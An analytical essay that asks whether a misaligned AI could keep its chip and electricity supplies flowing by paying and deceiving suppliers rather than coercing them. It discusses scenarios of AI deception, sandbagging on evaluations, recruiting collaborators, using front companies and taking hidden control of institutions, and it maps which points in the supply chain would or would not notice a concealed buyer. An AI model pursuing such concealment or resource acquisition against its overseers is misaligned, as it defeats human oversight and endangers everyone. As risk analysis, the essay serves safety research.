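# Could a misaligned AI keep chip and power supply chains running by payment and deception instead of force?

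## Why a misaligned AI would need human suppliers, and the argument that it need not force them

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much of the writing on the subject asks how such a system might gain power over people, but the system would first need to keep running. AI systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people wire and cool, with electricity from power plants that people repair. An AI that turned against all of these people at once would cut off its own supply of chips and electricity.

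A misaligned AI that needs human suppliers might force people to keep working. Or it might pay for chips and power like any other customer, while hiding whatever would make the sellers refuse. The argument for the second approach is that firms will sell to almost anyone who pays, and that a firm that makes valves or solvents often doesn't know where they end up.

### What keeps an AI running, and who does the work

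Large AI models run on specialised processors in data centres, which are warehouses full of servers. Making and running these processors takes many industries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists chip architecture, design software, manufacturing equipment, materials, fabrication, memory, packaging, server assembly, networking and cloud operation. A handful of firms dominate several of these stages. Nvidia designs leading processors and the software that many developers use with them. TSMC, in Taiwan, is central to fabricating advanced chips. Its fabs (chip factories) depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light. A small group of Korean and American firms makes the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor.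 The finished servers need a steady supply of electricity, cooling to remove the heat that nearly all of that electricity becomes, and someone to replace parts that wear out.

In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discussed why people still do so much of this work. Cotra is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee thinks fabs still need people mainly because of tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings keep a particular machine from producing a particular fault. He also guesses, while admitting that he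 doesn't know the industry well, that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining workers are there to deal with breakdowns.

Outside the fabs, people are more often needed because the work has to be done on site. Someone has to climb the telephone pole or crawl through a tight space to connect the fibre, and if a mine in Chile supplies a needed material, someone has to be there. In Lee's view, a robot may do 99% of the job, but the owner still hires a person for the rest, because a simple robot plus a person costs less than a robot that can do everything.

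Power plants and grids also need upkeep, which Cotra, in a January 2026 essay, compares to the way a living body fights decay. Just to stay powered, a population of AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the plants that power its chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power sources.

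Chip design is the stage closest to pure office work, and Cotra guesses that designers already use AI tools wherever they can. Factory floors are changing too, but the changes so far look modest, and fabs still need technicians. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) quotes a June 2026 news report that SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, is building digital twins (software replicas) of its fabs and plans to use Nvidia's software to improve how autonomous robots move around them.

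The number of bottlenecks in these supply chains favors payment over force. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that controlling one bottleneck does not remove dependence on the others, and that customers cannot quickly qualify (test and approve) alternative suppliers. An AI that captured a fab by threats would still need outside technicians and chemicals, and a working grid, to run it. It would have to coerce all of those suppliers at once, whereas ordinary purchase orders already reach them.

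### Self-sufficient AI, and the years before it

A misaligned AI would stop depending on human suppliers only if it became what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots, factories, mines and power plants to maintain and expand themselves without human work. Her test is whether the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed this milestone because people could not agree on whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived, and self-sufficiency leaves less room for disagreement. It depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be capable of running a power station through robots, but it would still lose power after humans died if nobody had installed the robots.

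Self-sufficiency matters to the risk of takeover because an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Cotra adds that AIs could get part of the way to self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret, into supplying what the AIs lack. She also thinks it plausible that AIs could hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks. So an AI's dependence on people doesn't guarantee safety, though it does mean the AI has to keep a great many of them working.

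Cotra and Lee disagree about how long that period will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's pessimism comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship's food-delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed on the verge of being everywhere. The company has grown a good deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though as far as he can tell no big technical breakthrough was missing. He thinks humanoid robots are much further behind. Their hands are crude compared with human hands, and a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not economical. Even after a good prototype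 exists, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are hundreds of millions of cheap, durable copies.

Manufacturers already build humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, and Cotra suspects they are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. She argues that companies will train AI systems on tacit knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a generally capable system could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent systems might do without humanoid robots and instead direct laboratory work towards tiny self-replicating machines.

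Neither forecast is based on a count of the workers involved. Cotra would like a detailed map of the whole production chain, with the number of people it needs, but does not have one. She guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed.

The sharper dispute is about the stage before an AI population becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra asked whether, well before that point, it could get by on a thousand people doing unskilled work, wearing head cameras and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI-run society of directed humans might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but said it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra then explained that she meant millions of robots, with a few thousand people handling the remaining tasks. Lee still said no, because those tasks are too scattered across the world.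 He added that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use bad robots that break down once a week and keep replacing them.

The number of people a misaligned AI needs affects which methods could work. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, as Cotra says, the AI could plausibly rely on a small group of coerced people or willing defectors. But tens of millions of workers could not all keep a secret, and forcing them to work would take something like a police state on several continents. Markets routinely coordinate that many strangers, so if Lee is right about the number, payment becomes more important to a misaligned AI.

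Lee said of the people with earpieces, "I don’t think the humans in that scenario would put up with that", and added that he hoped they wouldn't. But he was imagining people who know that an AI runs their society. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes nearly the same working conditions, but its workers want the jobs. An AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction, and people who have lost their jobs to automation flock to the sites for the high salaries and company shares. Real people might refuse to work this way, but Lee's objection gives no reason to expect that of well-paid workers who believe they have an ordinary employer.

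### Force, payment, deception and conviction

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists ways an AI might get human labour: payment (including to people willing to break the law), promises of things like wealth or health, persuasion, and coercion by threat or blackmail. His "persuasion" covers both lies and sincere moral appeals. Separating the two helps here because they leave the worker knowing very different things.

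A forced person works because they would be harmed for refusing. A paid person works for money or something else of value, including a promised reward. A deceived person works under a false belief about who is buying or what the work is for. A person who works from conviction knows whom they serve and thinks serving them is right.

The argument centres on a mix of payment and deception, in which a seller makes an ordinary sale to a buyer that is not what it appears to be. The money gives the seller a reason to deliver, and the deception removes the reason to refuse. Such a seller is an unwitting supplier. A willing collaborator knows whom it serves, had some choice, and serves for gain, safety or conviction, as many firms in occupied Europe did in the Second World War. Collaborators may buy through a front company, a legally registered firm that hides who is really buying, owning or giving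 instructions. A few collaborators running a front company can buy from many suppliers who suspect nothing.

Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about how AIs could defeat humanity, suggested that AIs could recruit human collaborators by manipulation, by blackmail, or by an honest offer, such as better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The recruits would then rent servers and buy property under their own names. Officially it would all belong to humans, so the authorities would find it hard to see anything wrong. An outsider might notice only people renting a lot of computing power for a trading business.

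Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already described a "covert preparation phase" that comes before any open move. Carlsmith, who drew on Bostrom's book for parts of his list, is more cautious about the odds, stressing that even very capable systems would find it hard to get from seeking power to holding it. In a long list of methods that includes weapons and hacking, he also notes that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services.

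### Where the AI sits, and what it has to hide

What an AI must conceal depends on where it operates. The easiest case to overlook is an AI that stays with the company that built it, while the company keeps buying chips and power for its own commercial reasons. Suppliers are not deceived about who the customer is or where the servers go. The AI must instead hide its goals from the developer's researchers and managers, from outside evaluators, and from whatever monitoring systems they use.

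Carlsmith argues that a misaligned AI with long-term aims might behave well while people test it, because looking useful and safe would get it deployed, and deployment brings influence. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because good behaviour wins it more responsibility, including the design of its own successor.

In the story, researchers do find evidence against Agent-4. Its performance on some alignment tasks improves when they add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity detect thoughts of deception and takeover. An employee leaks a memo describing the evidence to the press. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee still votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind, and the chip supply continues. Because an AI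 can be discovered without losing its supplies, an estimate of the risk has to consider both events.

An AI that acts outside its developer's control and buys through people or companies that conceal it has far more to hide. It has to hide that it is operating at all, who the real buyer is, what the goods are for and where the money came from. It also has to hide this from more parties: suppliers, banks, export-control officials and possibly the intermediaries themselves. Carlsmith mentions shell companies and the impersonation of humans as possible cover, but notes that manufacturing and technology development can require large and quite noticeable infrastructure.

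Payment and deception would be harder to use where the chip industry has few buyers and sellers. Governments can restrict exports of advanced processors and the equipment that makes them, and firms with scarce capacity choose whom to serve, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes. A hidden buyer would be one of many customers for ordinary servers, but ASML has very few customers for its extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and knows each of them well.

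In the last situation, AI in hidden control, the AI already directs important institutions while people believe that humans do. Orders, payments and deliveries can all be genuine and public, but the AI must hide that it makes the decisions, even from the officials who think they make them.

The race ending of *AI 2027* spends its last three years in this situation. By mid-2028 Agent-5, the successor AI, still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. By the end of that year, American and Chinese special economic zones, centrally planned by AI, produce a million new robots a month. Without trade, this robot economy would double in about a year, but trade with the human economy makes it double faster. In 2029 a few niche industries still sell to it, while most leaders and managers do their jobs in name only. The AI, by now a merger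 of the American and Chinese systems, waits unusually long before it kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion and it no longer needs them.

In the story, the AI starts inside its developer and gains hidden control without using any front companies. Buying through intermediaries is the hardest approach for the AI, and a misaligned system might never have to try it.

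### The argument as premises

Different authors supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Firms produce for whoever pays them.
2. Suppliers seldom know the final purpose of what they make.
3. A misaligned AI can command purchasing power, whether its own or somebody else's.
4. It can conceal what it has to conceal until it no longer needs human work.

If all four hold, the AI can keep chips and power coming without forcing anyone, up to the day it becomes self-sufficient.

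The premises about firms and suppliers concern the human economy, so one can check them against records of trade, war and fraud without knowing anything about AI. Carlsmith lists theft, investment, selling products and services, and influence over wealthy people or companies as ways an AI could gain purchasing power. He says the amount it could raise depends on its starting position and the competition. An AI inside its developer starts with a large advantage because the developer pays for its chips and power.

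*Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and argues that people will willingly give AI control. According to the essay, organisations connect AI to their systems because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy it used to cool its servers by 40%. Organisations choose the best system they can afford, so the first one strong enough to be dangerous will probably already be running a good part of the economy. Supervision costs money, so a trading firm that studies every recommendation from its AI earns less than a firm that follows an equally good AI without checking. Once people depend on a system, switching it off also harms them.

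For that last step the essay uses the death of Thomas Edison in 1931. The US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour, but critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The example shows well how quickly a society comes to rely on a technology, but it is a weaker guide to how people would respond to a threat, which the essay concedes is a stronger motive than honouring an inventor. As counterexamples, Carlsmith notes that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that people have largely left human cloning alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position. An organisation that keeps both the legal authority and the physical ability to stop a system may still have no workable alternative to it, but fallback systems, retained human expertise and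 rehearsed transitions make stopping easier.

Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario (2021) has no scheming AI. He imagines companies that automate one function after another, trade mostly with each other, and drift out of human control because each step is profitable. If that could happen without deception, then firms' willingness to work for whoever pays them is itself a hazard, and a misaligned AI would only have to avoid disrupting it.

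The argument depends most on the premise about concealment. The secret has to last as long as the AI needs people, and Cotra and Lee could not agree on how long that would be. An exposure rate (the chance per year that someone discovers a concealed operation) that leaves decent odds of secrecy over ten years can leave almost none over fifty. What the AI must conceal also depends on where it operates. An AI inside its developer doesn't need to hide its purchases, so everything depends on hiding its goals. If the AI buys through intermediaries, all four premises have to hold at once, and a good question from any bank or supplier can make one of them fail.

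Some recent theoretical work explains why the AI would drop the arrangement once it could. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the AI's gains from trade with humans shrink to zero as its dependence on them ends. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) makes a similar evolutionary argument that human help gives well-behaved AI lineages an advantage only while AIs need that help to keep going, so the advantage shrinks as they become more autonomous. Both are simplified models, but if they are roughly right, years of paying on time and treating suppliers well would be very weak evidence of what an AI would do once it no longer needed them.

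### Would an AI that can trade need to deceive anyone?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that a misaligned AI would have much reason to use force or fraud. He gives the example of an AI with roughly human-level abilities whose only goal is to make paperclips. Theft and fraud would put it at risk of deactivation, which would stop it from making paperclips. If it could own property, sign contracts and sell its work, it could buy paperclips openly and do better than it would by cheating. An attempted takeover might fail, and even planning one is dangerous because the plan can leak, which becomes more likely with every ally the AI recruits. Barnett does not claim that every possible AI would cooperate, but he thinks a sensible set of legal rights would give most of them no good reason to harm people.

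Barnett can accept the argument's points about firms and money, because an AI that buys openly still keeps its suppliers working by payment, but he denies that the AI would need to lie. His case depends on a legal order in which AIs can own things. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* discusses legal rights for AIs as a proposal, made by Salib and Goldstein in 2026. Without such rights, an AI that wants to buy something for itself has to do it through somebody else.

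Even if the AI had these rights, lawful trade might serve it better than clumsy crime but worse than trade combined with undetected crime. Barnett answers that societies adjust their rules when cheating becomes advantageous, and that in the near term people keep enough control of the physical world to retaliate. Both points seem right for as long as people hold that control. The mutualism paper formalizes this limit: institutions protect humans only while the AI's dependence on them and what it would lose from conflict together exceed the share that humans need. Laws could still protect people after they lost their leverage if something else kept those laws binding, but it is unclear what would.

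Bargains can fail even before that point. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which grew partly out of an online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai, applies a standard bargaining model of war to AIs with broadly human capabilities. In such models, two sides that could both gain from a deal may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other's promises. The paper finds both problems especially likely between AIs and humans, in part because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems hard to interpret.

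Barnett's strongest point is that each willing collaborator knows something and can reveal it. But this risk grows with the number of people who know, and a supply chain can involve many people while very few of them know anything. An AI inside its developer may need no human allies, while one buying through intermediaries probably needs some. Unwitting suppliers might also expose the second AI by connecting the invoices and delivery addresses they hold.

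### Would logistics make it slow and visible?

Other sceptics argue that unless an AI invents something that removes the need for long supply chains, it has to acquire chips, robots and power plants in the ordinary way, which takes time. If it wrecked the human economy in the process, it would also wreck the industries it relies on. Grids would fail within days and generators within weeks or months. On this view, the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that the AI no longer needs humans. That would take long enough for people to notice and respond, and in the meantime, measures that keep AIs under control inside their developers' data centres would be very valuable.

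One reply is that an AI would depend on human suppliers less than it seems. In this scenario, everyone has died, and an AI of human genius level runs on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. It scavenges more chips and panels from houses and data centres, builds more robots from spare parts, and has decades to work out how to make new chips, perhaps by methods far slower and simpler than those today's industry uses to keep costs down. Solar panels can last thirty years, and the setup needs no grid. In debate, the sceptical side granted that an AI with its own solar supply could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The scenario assumes a very capable AI that needs very little hardware, whereas today's largest models need far more.

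I think a more useful reply accepts that the process would be slow, and most of that reply is already in the sceptics' own account of how a takeover would probably go. They expect an AI to use existing industry and wait while people automate their own jobs. This is the payment route, and logistics is a reason to prefer it, because the AI needs grid crews and fab technicians to turn up for work for as long as it depends on them.

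A new fab costs billions of dollars and can't be hidden, but it alarms nobody when a well-known company has ordered it. If an AI is operating inside its developer, growth in its chips and power is part of the company's growth and looks that way to outsiders. In *AI 2027*, the robot factories are built in full view and investors compete to fund them. The logistics objection is strongest against an AI that buys through intermediaries. That AI would need an explanation for every large site and every unusual order. How good the explanation has to be depends on how much a supplier several steps away can infer from the order it receives.

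## How orders move a supply chain whose members do not know the final purpose

How much a supplier can learn from an order depends on how much the buyer has to reveal to place it. Two classic economics essays explain why the buyer often has to reveal very little.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that a central board could not plan an economy because the knowledge it would need exists only in scattered pieces. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Nobody could collect all of this in time to use it, so the people on the spot have to make the decisions. But they also have to respond to distant events that they may never hear about, and Hayek argued that the price system lets them do so.

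### Tin and pencils

Hayek's example is tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for it, or a source of it disappears. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so its users use less, and they don't need to know which of the two things happened. The few people who know about the new demand move supplies towards it, and others see the gap this leaves and fill it from elsewhere. The effect spreads to substitutes for tin, then to substitutes for those, and to everything that contains any of them. Eventually tens of thousands of people have changed what they do, though perhaps only a handful know why.

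Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) makes a similar point about motives. The essay traces the making of a pencil, from the loggers who cut cedar in California and Oregon and the miners who dig graphite in what is now Sri Lanka to the factory that glues the two together. Read also counts the people who made the saws, poured the concrete for the mill's hydroelectric dam and kept the lighthouses along the shipping route. He says that millions of people have a hand in the pencil, including some who have never seen one. According to Read, none of them does the work because he wants a pencil; they work for what they can buy with the money, and nobody directs the whole process.

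Both writers meant this as praise for markets. If a misaligned AI placed the orders, most of the people who might refuse to help it would not know they were helping it.

Read's pencil story shows that people can make things without knowing the purpose. But his loggers would have carried on even if someone had told them where the cedar was going, because nobody objects to pencils. The story doesn't show how many people would stop after learning of a purpose they hated, or whether stopping would do any good. Hayek says goods keep flowing because another supplier steps in at once when one fails to deliver. If he is right, one supplier's refusal matters a great deal when it is the only supplier, but little when there are many.

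Hayek's argument also has to be extended somewhat to cover purchase orders. His tin users adjust "without an order being issued" because the price is enough. Someone who buys AI chips does issue an order, with a specification, a quantity, a delivery date, a name and an address, and a seller could learn a good deal from these. The buyer stays hidden only if the seller has no use for the information, or if it is lost as the order passes from firm to firm. Nearly all of it is lost in the case of a drum of solvent, but a seller who has to design a product around the customer can't start work without it.

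### Following one order

Manufacturers group their suppliers into tiers. A tier-one supplier sells to the maker of the final product, a tier-two supplier sells to tier one, and so on. Suppose a company wants ten thousand AI accelerators, which are specialised processors for AI.

A chip designer such as Nvidia will usually know who is buying on this scale. Its engineers may help plan the installation, and export controls on advanced chips give it a legal reason to care where they go. If the buyer orders through a server maker or distributor, the designer may have to rely on what that intermediary reports. The designer will learn very little from the stated use, which will be something like training and running AI models, because almost every accelerator on the market is used for that.

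The designer gets its chips from a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. Making an advanced chip takes months, so the designer orders on a forecast of what all its customers will want instead of waiting for each customer's order. Our ten thousand accelerators are a small part of a much larger run of identical chips, and nobody at the foundry could tell which wafers are for this buyer. TSMC can see from the design that it is making an AI accelerator, but not which data centre will use it. According to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips From China* (2025), the company told investors that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and how. Some of its AI chips had already reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries.

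Most of the foundry's own workers know less than that. TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that only authorised staff can see any particular customer's engineering and production data. It had 90,557 employees at the end of the year, nearly 25,000 of them technicians, and it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Foundries keep this data secret because their customers compete with one another, but the same rule would protect a customer hiding a harmful purpose just as well.

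The memory maker supplies stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the foundry can package with the processor. The memory maker's engineers need to know which accelerator the memory is for, since it has to work with the processor, and the sales staff learn roughly how many accelerators the designer expects to sell. Neither group needs to know who will buy the finished product.

By the time demand reaches ASML, which makes the lithography machines, it is mostly no longer tied to the original order. A foundry buys a machine because it expects to need the capacity for years, and with different masks (the templates for the circuit patterns) the same machine can print phone processors or accelerators. ASML knows the fab well because its staff install the machine and help keep it running, but they support everything the fab makes, not a particular customer's chips. A firm further back in the chain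 that makes a replacement pump or valve may know only the part number and the delivery date.

Chemical and gas companies also know the foundry much better than they know its customers. Most of TSMC's chemical suppliers have put their new operations near its main fabs. TSMC periodically audits its gas and wafer suppliers and sends experts into material suppliers' plants to train the staff. TSMC learns whether the gas meets its standards, but the gas company doesn't inspect TSMC in return. It sees only how much gas TSMC wants, and a rise could mean more accelerators or more phones.

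Suppliers can see more of the buyer once the chips leave the foundry. A server assembler puts the chips into racks, in a configuration somebody chose, and ships the racks to an address. The data centre's owner knows who signed the lease and how much power and cooling each rack needs, and the electricians know the building. The power company has a contract with a named customer, knows the site, and can track hourly consumption, though a steady load looks much the same whatever the model is used for.

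Firms near the data centre know the buyer's name, and firms further up the chain know the product or just an ingredient of it. None of them learns the buyer's ultimate aims through normal business. A bank or an export-control officer might also ask about the owner, the destination and the declared use, but an AI's developer could answer all of these questions honestly and still be wrong about its AI's aims.

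### How far companies can see

Companies have tried to see further along their supply chains, mostly from the buyer back to the suppliers, with poor results. In McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* (2025), a survey of 100 companies, 95% could see the risks at their tier-one suppliers, but only 42% could see into tier two or beyond. The share that could see into tier two had risen by 22 percentage points in a year, which McKinsey thinks may be due to tariffs, since companies had to show where their components came from. A year earlier, McKinsey (2024) surveyed 88 supply chain leaders and found that companies were learning more about tier one at the expense of the deeper tiers.

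A company can also know that a supplier exists without knowing much about it. In the 2025 survey, 58% of companies had mapped their tier-two suppliers, but fewer than half said they had regular direct contact with them. Some blamed a lack of staff or technology, and some said their tier-one suppliers were reluctant to introduce them. Managers do see this as a problem. Respondents to KPMG's *2026 supply chain survey* (2026) ranked multi-tier supplier risk second, behind cyber security.

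*Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, suggests that even a military buyer, which worries about sabotage and has legal powers, does not always know where its parts come from. The Department of Defense relies on more than 200,000 suppliers. The main federal procurement database lists the United States as the country of origin for about 96% of what the department spent on goods between 2020 and 2024, but it doesn't record where the parts came from. It lists 114 of the 115 active contracts for the F-35 fighter as American, yet the department learned through the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, that some of the aircraft contained magnets from China.

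In 2020 the department began a project to trace F-35 suppliers, and later widened it to about 40,000 parts. By April 2025 it had country-of-origin data on the first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 of those parts. Officials estimated that they had such data for less than 10% of the firms that provide those suppliers with components and raw materials, mainly, they said, because contracts don't require suppliers to provide it. Some officials told GAO that the information was readily available, while others expected that collecting it would cost too much or that suppliers would refuse. The department had never tested who was right, and it accepted GAO's recommendation to do so.

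These figures are only indirect evidence, because they describe how well buyers can trace their suppliers, while a misaligned AI would be worried about suppliers tracing their buyers. But buyers have strong reasons to trace the chain, such as shortages, tariffs and spies, and they still lose track of it after a step or two. A supplier of screws or solvents has fewer reasons. It may want to know whether demand will last, but a sales forecast is enough for that. Unless export law requires them to look, such firms are unlikely to trace their buyers further than the Pentagon can trace its suppliers.

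An investigator who collects the pieces can still uncover a supply chain that none of its members sees whole, so their ignorance protects the AI less than it may seem to. The F-35 audit describes what one organisation knew when its suppliers did not have to tell it, and most of the missing information was in somebody's files. Hayek thought that markets work because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". Because each firm knows its neighbours, an investigator can trace the chain from one firm to the next.

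### Where the seller knows the buyer

At a few points in the chain, a buyer can't go unnoticed. The clearest example is the leading-edge foundry. TSMC had 69.9% of the world foundry market in 2025 and Samsung, in second place, had 7.2%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce that Focus Taiwan reported in March 2026. These shares cover older chips as well as leading-edge ones. A buyer that TSMC turned away would have few other foundries to choose from.

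TSMC's sales are concentrated too. Its largest customer brought in 19% of its revenue in 2025 and the second largest 17%. According to its previous annual report, its ten largest customers accounted for 68% of revenue in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 76% in 2024, when hundreds of others made up less than a quarter. TSMC knows who its customers are, but it doesn't publish the names of the top two. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies the largest as Nvidia. The identification seems to rest on a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to a Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on a semiconductor forum.

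TSMC also has to work with its customers for a long time. They design their chips with software that TSMC has certified and technical files that it supplies. A dedicated service team helps them through design and manufacturing, and TSMC holds quarterly reviews with them. It also plans its factories around their future needs. At its annual meeting in June, TSMC (2026) said it was bringing production at its second Arizona fab forward to the second half of 2027 and had bought more land nearby because it expected several years of strong AI demand. An unknown buyer with money would be asking for a share of capacity that TSMC is planning around its existing customers.

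Hayek's tin is a poor model here. Anyone can buy tin at the market price, and the seller needn't care who they are. But when capacity is scarce and the seller decides who gets it, a high bid may not be enough, and the seller has a reason to ask who is bidding and whether they will still be around in three years. The seller also has a legal reason to ask. TSMC lists export controls that could stop it from supplying certain customers among its business risks.

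An unknown buyer would find it hard to order chips directly from a foundry, but the chips that reached Huawei are the main reason not to overstate this barrier. A foundry can know its direct customer well and still be wrong about the customer behind it. TSMC in effect admitted in a warning to investors that it can't guarantee where its chips go after it sells them.

The maker of a lithography machine knows more about where its product goes. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet machines. Each one arrives in pieces, ASML's staff assemble it inside the fab, and it needs parts, adjustments and software for as long as it runs. A buyer who had misled ASML about the sale would have to keep misleading the engineers who came to the fab. ASML could also stop sending them, so it keeps some power over a machine after selling it, unlike a maker of solvents or screws.

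Electricity is the other difficulty. A large AI data centre can use as much power as a city, so nobody can connect one to the grid unnoticed. The utility or grid operator first has to study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the load, and it may have to build a new substation. It will ask how much power the customer needs, by when, and whether the customer can pay if the project falls through. The building usually needs planning permission, and the backup generators often need an air-pollution permit. In many places officials hold public hearings, where residents ask about noise, water and their electricity bills.

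The hearings are less of a test than they sound, because residents want to know what the data centre will do to the neighbourhood and can fight a project for years without asking what its models are for. Well-known technology companies have also often applied through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, under confidentiality agreements with local officials, to keep their plans from competitors and land sellers, so secrecy at this stage is too common to alarm anyone. But an applicant can't hide the size and location of the site, and somebody has to be legally responsible for it. Building a private power plant would avoid part of the grid study, but the plant would need turbines or solar panels, land, probably fuel, and permits of its own.

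These bottlenecks give sceptics about a covert AI economy a fairly good case, because the firms whose refusal would matter are mostly also the ones best placed to notice a strange buyer. If one gas supplier refused an order, another could fill it. But a refusal by TSMC, ASML or the local grid operator could stop a project, and all of them deal with a customer they can identify.

An AI could instead rent computing power from a cloud company that has already bought the chips and connected the building to power. The company has many other customers, and the AI would not need its own fab because everybody else's demand keeps the fabs open. But a renter is easier to cut off than an owner, since the cloud company can see how much computing power each account uses and can switch an account off. Renting might keep a small operation running for a long time. To grow very large this way, an AI would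 have to become one of the cloud company's biggest customers, and companies tend to get to know their biggest customers.

### Who would have to be deceived

In all three situations, the AI would not need to deceive firms far up the chain. A gas company that sells to TSMC correctly believes that it is selling gas to TSMC. It would supply the AI unwittingly even though nobody had lied to it, and an auditor would find no false document in its files. This is the strongest part of the argument that an AI could keep its supplies without force, and Hayek's and Read's observations support it well. Appeals to the conscience of these suppliers would also achieve little, because they could not tell which sales to refuse.

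To succeed, an AI that buys through intermediaries would have to get past the few firms that do check their customers. Its intermediaries would have to give consistent, satisfactory answers to a chip seller, a data centre owner and a power company. This probably gets much harder as the operation grows, because only large buyers need their own foundry capacity or a new substation. A small operation could survive, but it would still depend on an industry that other people's orders support.

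An AI in hidden control of a government or a large company could pass these checks much more easily, because its orders and permits would be genuine. If it also influenced the officials who grant permits or enforce export controls, some of the people who should question its orders would be taking its advice.

An AI inside its developer doesn't look suspicious when it orders accelerators, because the developer and its rivals already want as many as they can get. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as of their first-quarter results in 2026, planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before. That total includes offices and warehouses as well as data centres, so not all of it is AI spending. Still, it is almost six times TSMC's 2025 sales, and 1% of it is more than $7 billion.

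Amid spending on that scale, suppliers could not pick out purchases that served an AI's own ends, and there might be none to pick out. A misaligned AI inside its developer would benefit from the same chips and power contracts that the company would have bought for a well-behaved one. Closer checks on customers could stop a front company from buying chips or power, but they would not affect this AI's supplies. Those supplies do depend on the company being able to keep paying for them.

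## Where the money to pay suppliers would come from

An AI working inside its developer would pay suppliers with money from the company's customers, investors and lenders. An AI that buys through intermediaries would have to earn, borrow, raise or steal the money itself. An AI in hidden control of a government could also use tax revenue or money the central bank creates.

### What AI companies can pay

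Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, so its figures are firmer than most in the industry. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), roughly fourteen times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $693 million, although its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to an updated filing (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

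OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and most press figures come from unnamed people. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September. A Wall Street Journal article, also published by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put it at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Reuters could not immediately verify that number, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) bases its third-quarter figure of $10 billion on one unnamed person. That is a rate of $40 billion a year, which for a growing company fits $50 billion better than $70 billion, but all three figures are unconfirmed. The annual figures are also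 projections from recent sales, not money received.

A leading-edge fab costs roughly $20 billion or more to build, and a gigawatt data centre costs perhaps $40 to $50 billion, including its AI chips. Nine months of Anthropic's revenue would pay for one such fab, or most of one such data centre, if the company had no other expenses.

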